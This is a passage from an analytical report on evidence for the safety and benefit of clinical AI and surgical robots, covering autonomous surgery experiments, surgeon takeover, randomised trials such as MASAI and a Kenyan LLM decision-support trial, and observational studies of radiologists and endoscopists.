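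Other people also affect whether someone follows a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which participants could follow a robot or a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. Staff who know the right exit could therefore lead people there when a robot is faulty. But if a few people follow the robot the wrong way, others may follow them.

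By then, the same project had tested nearly 70 people in physical evacuations, some led by a single robot and others guided by a chain of robots that each point to the next. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues used video of 14 people to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next (*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, 2023). Such models could help engineers compare evacuation plans, but 14 people are too few to represent frail patients or visitors with small children.

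### A robot that removes part of a gallbladder's connections

When a robot performs surgery, an error can injure the patient before anyone has time to stop it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested *SRT-H*, a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, on pig gallbladders. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips shut the duct and artery that connect it to the body, then cuts between the clips. SRT-H carries out this stage in 17 steps by controlling a da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon normally steers.

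The surgical robot's software has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner examines recent camera images and writes a short instruction in English. The instruction gives either the next step, such as gripping the gallbladder, or a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A second program turns the instruction and the images into about two seconds of movement.

The team trained both parts on about 18,000 short demonstrations by people operating the robot. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover, according to the *SRT-H* project page.

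SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The project page shows it recovering after its gripper missed the gallbladder and after it aimed a clip at both tubes instead of one.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports that the planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. It could still succeed, probably because it looked again three seconds later and could try something else. Retrying can fix a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut in the wrong place.

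SRT-H succeeded in all eight trials, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. Long procedures also need very reliable steps, since a 17-step sequence with no recovery would succeed only 84% of the time if each step succeeded 99% of the time. The organs were outside the body, where they did not bleed or move with the animal's breathing. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower.

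SRT-H still paused while people loaded new clips and exchanged the clip applier for the cutting tool, which is normally a nurse's job. Because its instructions are in ordinary English, a surgeon could also replace one with a spoken correction, which the project page presents as an important safeguard.

However, nobody intervened in the eight test runs, so the runs provide no evidence about how well spoken corrections work. A surgeon would have to notice that a clip was heading for the wrong tube, decide what to say and say it while the arm kept moving. Speech may be suitable for guiding the robot between steps, but a stop button would be safer during a step.

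### Operations on living animals

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, tested a two-armed robot that removes a rabbit's appendix, cutting the tissue with an electric current. They trained its controller on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four live rabbits with ordinary instruments fitted with sensors. They then used the robot on four other rabbits.

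The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any time. The robot completed three of the four operations in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position at the handover, and a safety limit stopped the robot before it could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

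The robot depended on the surgeon's key presses to identify the current phase. The team had built software to recognise the phase from video, but during the operations it agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time. In earlier simulations, the controller reached the tissue and closed its jaws on it safely in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase, but in only 25% when similar software supplied the phase. The robot could carry out the movements but could not reliably determine when to make them, so the team left that decision to the surgeon.

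The system also allowed electric current only when the controller had requested it twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, and the surgeon's side of the system permitted it. The jaw was closed at every recorded moment of cutting. Three successes in four animals are still weak evidence, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

In other animal experiments, people do more of the work. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs in which a surgeon controlled a humanoid robot from a console, the usual way to control a robot in operations on patients. The animal's breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base shifted the points where the instruments entered the body, a problem that an experiment on a removed organ would not have revealed.

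### Taking back control

If a surgical robot fails while operating autonomously, the surgeon has to notice, take control and repair the situation. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts two ways to decide when the surgeon takes over. In the first, the surgeon decides, and so has to watch constantly and predict well what the robot will do next. In the second, the robot requests help when its estimated uncertainty is high. The surgeon then has less to watch, but the robot gives no warning when it is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, so a safe design would probably use both.

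Neither the SRT-H runs nor the rabbit operations measured how well a surgeon takes over from a robot that fails partway through. The operation on the fourth rabbit came closest, but the robot stopped before doing anything, so there was no damage to repair.

A factory experiment gives a rough idea of the delay when a person takes over from a robot. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator took over by remote control after a bolt-tightening tool failed. It took 3 to 10 seconds from stopping the robot to gaining effective control. The operator then completed the job in 19 of 20 trials. In the remaining trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice, although the screen showed the arm's position.

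A surgeon could be slower, because the factory figure is measured from when the robot stops and leaves out the time needed to notice a fault. A ten-second pause is also less safe in surgery than when fitting a bolt, because a half-cut artery keeps bleeding.

Researchers could measure how surgeons take over from a robot by having it operate on removed organs and making it fail at unpredictable moments. They would record how long the surgeon takes to notice the failure, gain control and make the first safe movement, and what damage occurs in the meantime. The results would be more realistic if the surgeons had watched the robot succeed for several hours beforehand than if they expected a failure.

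### Holding the camera and passing objects

Some robots take over a small job that is easy to hand back. In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and keeps the surgeon's instruments in view. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) lists an experiment in which a camera that moved by itself cut task completion time by about 25%. The camera also reduced workload in a ten-person user study.

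*Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) tested a camera robot in a live pig. The surgeon could move the camera by its handle, then let the robot follow the instruments. This is a good first use of autonomy because the surgeon sees immediately if the view is wrong and can correct it by hand. Losing sight of a bleeding vessel can still cause harm, so the risk stays small only if the surgeon can take the handle quickly.

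Handing over an object is difficult because both partners have to agree on when and where to let go. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) trained a robot on handovers performed by a human operator, then compared the robot with the operator in a user study. The robot learned much of the operator's timing and positioning but still performed significantly worse. Users also faced a trade-off between a robot that waits for a clear signal and one that anticipates what they need. For a scalpel, waiting is safer, even if it takes a few seconds longer.

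Such comparisons also depend on the choice of human partner. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* kept the same surgeon and compared an autonomous assistant with human assistants at three skill levels, the most expert of whom had worked with that surgeon for a long time. A robot might outperform a stranger but not a familiar colleague, so a hospital needs to know which of them it would replace.

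### Injuries per hour of joint work

Teams in these experiments differ from hospital teams in ways that affect safety. The Lego builders worked with a researcher who played a colleague and never helped with the planning. The fire volunteers met their robot minutes before they had to depend on it. Ward staff would share a robot for months, learn how it behaves, find ways around its delays and train newcomers to use it. Hour-long experiments cannot show whether that experience makes staff safer or more complacent.

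The measure that would best describe safety is the number of injuries or near misses per hour of joint work. The experiments with the clearest records of time are far too short to estimate it:

| Experiment | Approximate total time with the robot |
|---|---|
| Lego assembly, 24 people | 18 hours |
| Simulated labour ward, 24 clinicians | 8 hours |
| Robot on the real labour ward, 3 users | 3 hours |
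| Appendix removal, 3 completed operations | 66 seconds |

If nobody was injured in 18 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one injury every six hours. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, researchers would need about 30,000 hours without an injury. One laboratory could hardly collect that many hours, but 100 hospital robots working eight hours a day would reach that total in under six weeks.

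Near misses happen more often than injuries, so counting them would let researchers assess safety sooner. If a robot had one every 100 hours, 1,000 hours would produce about ten. Researchers would have to define a near miss in advance, for example as any moment when a moving robot comes closer to a person than its protective distance, or when a surgeon takes back control to prevent harm. The robot's own sensors could count the first kind, so busy staff would not have to report them.

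## Randomised trials in routine care

The number of injuries per hour can show that a system is dangerous, but not whether patients would have been better off without it. To test that, researchers randomly assign patients to care with the AI or to usual care, then compare outcomes. If the groups are large, they should differ only in the use of the AI. Trials in routine care also involve real patients, so the AI makes mistakes as often as it would in ordinary use, and a mistake can lead to a late diagnosis or a death.

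Comparisons without randomisation can mislead. Many hospitals use software that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that patients did better with alerts in seven of ten non-randomised studies, but that three earlier randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. One likely explanation is that care can improve between the "before" and "after" periods of a study for reasons unrelated to the alerts. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which deaths fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but the alert may have caused all, some or none of that fall.

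### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

The simplest design randomises patients, but it works poorly if the same clinician treats both groups. If an AI reminds a clinician to test a feverish child for malaria, the clinician will probably remember to test the next feverish child too, even if that child is in the comparison group. The trial will then underestimate the AI's effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomised 103 clinicians in Kenya, and each patient's group depended on which clinician they saw.

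This has a cost. One clinician's patients tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Researchers must multiply the number of patients they need by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar results are among patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Their target of 9,000 patients was therefore statistically equivalent to about 6,000 individually randomised patients.

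Wilson and colleagues randomised patients rather than doctors, because many doctors look after each hospital inpatient. A median of seven people saw each patient's alerts. When a system changes a whole hospital's routine, researchers randomise hospitals instead. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital or ward eventually gets the system, in random order. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned trial of this kind, which will count cardiac arrests and record what staff do after each alert.

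### MASAI: one radiologist or two

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. It is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

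In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and the second can see the first one's decision. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a program called Transpara scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. If it was 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after first reading the images without the marks. They had instructions to recall any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

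The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly after a normal mammogram, and others were visible on the mammogram but overlooked. Interval cancers usually have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening.

| | AI group | Two radiologists without AI |
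|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design suits a method that has another advantage, in this case less reading for radiologists. Before the trial starts, researchers choose the margin, which is the largest worsening they will accept. In MASAI it was 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women. Choosing the margin means deciding how many more late diagnoses to accept in return for saving radiologists' time, much like setting the cost c in a deferral rule.

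The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so the AI group passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction that ecancer reports could be due to chance. The result is compatible with between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

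The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them raise sensitivity. The gain held for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous than those confined to the milk ducts. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

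The clearest benefit was a lower workload. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved.

### What MASAI can say about the division of work

In MASAI, the AI group differed from the other group in several ways at once. Most women had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw a risk score and the program's marks on suspicious areas, and a separate rule applied to the riskiest 1%. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks. Two radiologists with marks on every suspicious image might have found still more cancers, and one radiologist without marks might have found fewer. Separating the effects would require at least four groups, one for each combination of with or without sorting and with or without marks.

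The interim analysis does show where the cancers were:

| AI score | Women | Reading | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One radiologist, no marks | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One radiologist, with marks | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two radiologists, with marks | 208 |

Sorting assigned a second reader to the 7% of women who had 85% of the cancers found. Women who scored 10 would have had two radiologists anyway, so any gain in detection among them must have come from the marks, the scores or the recall rule.

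Lång and colleagues designed the trial to make use of the AI's influence on radiologists. They expected a high score to make radiologists search harder and a low score to make them raise fewer false alarms. The rate of false alarms did not change, so they concluded that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. But that rate does not measure how often radiologists trust a low score and overlook a cancer. Such misses can show up later as interval cancers, and the AI group did not have more of these.

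In the reader study of NHS breast screening described earlier, radiologists detected fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked unaided. MASAI's results are compatible with a similar loss, provided it affected few women and the AI helped with many others. The trial measured the net effect at the AI's real error rate, which a reader study cannot do. The net effect may differ elsewhere, because MASAI used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

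### An LLM that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care, often without a senior colleague to consult. Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics of a private network in and around Nairobi. As an officer typed notes, the LLM GPT-4o checked them against Kenyan guidelines and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The advice appeared without the officer asking for it, and the officer could ignore it. Fifty-two officers had the tool and 51 used the same records system without it.

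The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those without it (0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because randomising 103 officers left the groups unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, and a second clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the AI group's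 raw failure rate could be higher even if the AI helped. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is compatible with no effect.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as one of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Hospital admissions and deaths are a more objective measure, but only 31 occurred among the patients analysed, and a trial that used them as its outcome might need more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits, such as preventing a stroke ten years later because the AI prompted an officer to treat high blood pressure.

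Reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the AI. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. Some of this difference may be due to officers copying the AI's suggestions into the record. There was no significant improvement in what officers did, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure. An earlier study in the same clinics, described in the next section, found fewer clinical errors with a nearly identical tool.

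Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their decision justified in 28.4%. Officers may sometimes have had reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test, but the main problem seems to have been that they relied too little on good advice.

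About 4% of the red alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, far below the error rate in the experiments with planted errors. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not help patients whose officers disregard correct warnings.

### Alerts that failed

The kidney alert that Wilson and colleagues tested in 2018 and 2019 was much simpler and used a fixed rule instead of machine learning. If a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose by a set amount, a pop-up appeared when anyone who could order treatment opened the record. It offered a set of tests but no advice specific to the patient, and nurses and pharmacists did not see it.

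The trial included 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 0.93 to 1.13). There was a worrying difference between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without (relative risk 1.82, 1.22 to 2.72). In the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

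The higher death rate could also be due to chance. There were only 92 deaths in the two hospitals, and Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results. But the death rate in those hospitals had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Extra intravenous fluids, other alerts and the type of clinician who saw the alert did not explain the deaths. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary.

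An independent board checked the trial's data four times but did not look at each hospital separately, so it could have missed harm in two small hospitals. Ethics committees had waived patients' consent, partly because they thought an alert was unlikely to affect anybody's welfare. Later evidence is a little more favourable: *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts, but no reduction in deaths.

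### Trials in which patients did better

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, an AI read patients' heart tracings and warned the responsible doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. The trial randomised 15,965 patients, and 3.6% of the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. This is about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk tracings. With alerts, their risk of dying was about 31% lower (10% to 47%), and they received more intensive care.

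This alert may have worked better than the kidney alert because it gave doctors new information. Doctors can see a rise in creatinine in the test results, but they cannot easily read a patient's risk of death from a heart tracing. This fits the model of Amin and colleagues, in which advice helps most when it overlaps little with what the clinician already knows. However, the trials differed in many other ways, and the researchers do not know exactly how the heart alert prevented deaths.

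*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 77 Chinese hospitals, which treated 21,603 stroke patients. In 38 of the hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of patients in those hospitals had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of vascular disease, compared with 3.9% in the other hospitals (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). The difference lasted for a year, and serious bleeding did not increase.

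Disability and total deaths did not differ significantly. Patients received 91.4% of the recommended care in the hospitals with the software and 89.8% in the others, a difference that seems small for a one-quarter reduction in vascular events. The software may have improved care in ways this measure does not cover. Staff also knew which hospitals had the software, which could have influenced how they recorded events. Like MASAI, the trial tested a package, so it cannot show which of the software's functions helped.

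Better care doesn't always measurably improve patient outcomes. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a trial that randomised doctors to receive AI feedback on their treatment of sepsis. Compliance with SEP-1, a US standard for sepsis care, was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial had 301 patients, so it could have detected only a very large effect on deaths.

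### AI without review, and robots

In all these trials a clinician made the final decision. The nearest evidence on AI acting alone comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study that compared different readers on the same mammograms. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But radiologists also read those mammograms, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

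MASAI's interim figures suggest that if the program had cleared the low-risk cases (scores of 1 to 7) by itself, radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings, and screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers. Radiologists also recalled some women for reported symptoms such as a lump, so a hospital that delegated these cases would need another way to act on symptoms. Only a trial that delegated the cases could show how women would fare under such a system.

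Among robots, those that carry out a surgeon's plan have the longest follow-up. In 2020 Young-Hoo Kim and colleagues reported a randomised trial of about 1,400 patients in South Korea that compared knee replacement using ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, with conventional surgery. After an average of 13 years, they found no difference in knee function, loosening of the implant or complications. The trial therefore provides no evidence of long-term harm or benefit from robotic milling. There are no patient outcomes from the experiments with SRT-H and the appendix robot, which make more of their own decisions.

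### What trials miss

**Rare harms.** In the Kenyan trial, reviewers did not attribute any of the 33 serious adverse events to the AI. Finding no such harm among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600. At that rate, a network that treats 500,000 patients a year would see about 320 people harmed annually. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, for whom a wrong suggestion might be most dangerous. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial does not establish that care with the AI is as safe as care without it.

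The Kenyan trial lasted 12 weeks, which is probably too short for officers to lose skills they no longer practise. MASAI ran for 20 months, but its design would have hidden such a loss because the same 16 radiologists read for both the AI group and the comparison group, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If using the AI had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group, and the AI would have looked better. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to keep some clinicians away from the AI for years, or regularly test its users without it.

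MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the maker has since released version 2.1. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms taken before the AI was in use. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of the 200 interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

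An update that is better on average can still be worse for some women. With the new version, 58 of the cancers found at screening rose to a score of 10, while 11 dropped below 10. Under MASAI's rule, those 11 women would have had one reader instead of two. The new version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly (31.4%, up from 25.2%), which could lead to more false alarms if radiologists trust the score.

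Repeating a 100,000-woman trial for every software update is impractical, so Lång and colleagues are storing MASAI's mammograms to run new versions on them. This will show how the scores change, but hospitals will have to monitor the system in use to find out how radiologists respond to the new scores.

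## Studies and incident reports from systems in use

Once a hospital has adopted an AI system or a robot, researchers can study it without setting up a trial. They can follow far more patients this way, and see what staff do with the system on ordinary days. The drawback is that something other than the system may explain the results. Each common method invites a particular bias:

| Method | What researchers compare or count | Main bias |
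|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users | Results with the system and without it over the same period | Clinicians may choose when to use it, and for which patients |
| Before and after | Results before and after the system arrives | Workload, staff or patients may change at the same time |
| Registry | Details that clinics record for every procedure | The details may be a poor substitute for patients' health |
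| Incident database | Reports of harm or malfunction | People leave many events unreported, and reports do not show how often staff used the system |

### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinicians' notes

The Kenyan randomised trial, in which an LLM checked clinicians' notes but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, followed a larger study of nearly the same tool at the same provider, Penda Health. In the earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) analysed 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

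Penda randomly gave the AI tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, which avoided the usual problem of enthusiasts choosing to use it. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
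| Ordering tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The raters did not know who had the AI, so their disagreements are more likely to have hidden a difference than to have created one.

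A more serious concern is that the doctors judged the care only from the notes. The AI prompted clinicians to record more, and by the end of the study a typical note was 600 characters with the AI and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a child's chest but did not record it would be rated worse than one whom the AI had reminded to record it. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where such reminders would help most. However, the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions with the AI, which is harder to explain by fuller notes.

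The gains also depended on coaching. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then asked experienced colleagues to coach the clinicians who had the AI, and showed each of these clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate for clinicians without the AI stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI and the coaching.

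### Why patients' results did not clearly change

Penda called patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those whose clinician had the AI, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. The randomised trial followed nearly all its patients and also found no significant difference.

The AI could reduce errors without measurably changing outcomes, because most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. Suppose the AI prevents seven treatment errors in every 100 visits, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, a change far too small for the trial to detect.

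Patients' behaviour can also make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who wanted antibiotics may have been satisfied once they got them. The trial counted unplanned care elsewhere as a sign of treatment failure, so a clinician who followed the AI's advice and refused an unnecessary antibiotic could have increased the number of recorded failures.

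The two studies also differed in how much Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts. Their trial started four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group may already have learned from the AI. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and barely changed among those who could not. Any habits that clinicians carried into the trial's comparison group would have made the AI look less useful.

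The trial is better evidence on whether patients benefit in the short term, while the earlier study is better evidence that clinicians change what they do, or at least what they record, when a provider coaches them to respond to the alerts.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

The PRAIM study followed breast screening at 12 sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women, more than four times as many as in the Swedish MASAI trial. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. The study counted a woman in the AI group if either of her radiologists used that viewer.

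The viewer's AI tagged more than half of all examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judged one of the 1.5% most suspicious examinations to be normal, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists opened the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and read the rest in their usual software, partly because their usual software had better tools for difficult images. The group without AI therefore had a higher proportion of women with cancer, so a simple comparison would make radiologists without AI look better at finding cancer than they were.

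Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its readers would use the AI, given who they were and whether the AI had tagged the examination normal. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 "normal" examinations, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both sets have a total weight of 9. Radiologists who always or never used the AI get almost no weight, because their examinations can't be used to compare reading with and without it.

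| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers (interval 5.7 to 30.8) and recalled 2.5% fewer women, though the difference in recalls could be due to chance. Without weighting, the gain in cancers found was less than half as large, and recalls were 16% higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues obtained similar results with several other adjustments, but none of them can correct for reasons for choosing the software that the researchers did not record. For example, a radiologist might have switched software after glancing at a worrying image that the AI had not tagged as normal.

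The software's safety net alerted radiologists in 2,233 examinations. They changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

The "normal" tags may have led to some missed cancers. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group and 25 among the 107,164 in the other group, or 1.3 and 2.3 per 10,000. They may have looked less carefully at images the AI had tagged as normal, which took a median of 16 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for untagged ones. But the difference in detection rates is barely larger than chance could produce, and radiologists may have moved odd-looking "normal" images to their usual software. Even if the tags caused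 the whole difference, they would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net.

More than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have become dangerous. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would show whether earlier detection spared women a later diagnosis.

### Does working with AI weaken unaided skill?

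People need to keep their own skills to catch an AI's errors. The best-known evidence that they may lose them comes from colonoscopy, where software draws a box around possible polyps on the endoscopist's screen. Endoscopists measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, the centres chose at random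 which colonoscopies would use AI after its introduction, so endoscopists could not have assigned the easier patients to one group.

However, the comparison over time was not randomised. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried endoscopists may have found fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI supports this suspicion, because it was also below the original 28.4%, at 25.3% according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something else may have lowered it for everyone.

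The fall was also larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled endoscopists can be affected, but chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had a lucky three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

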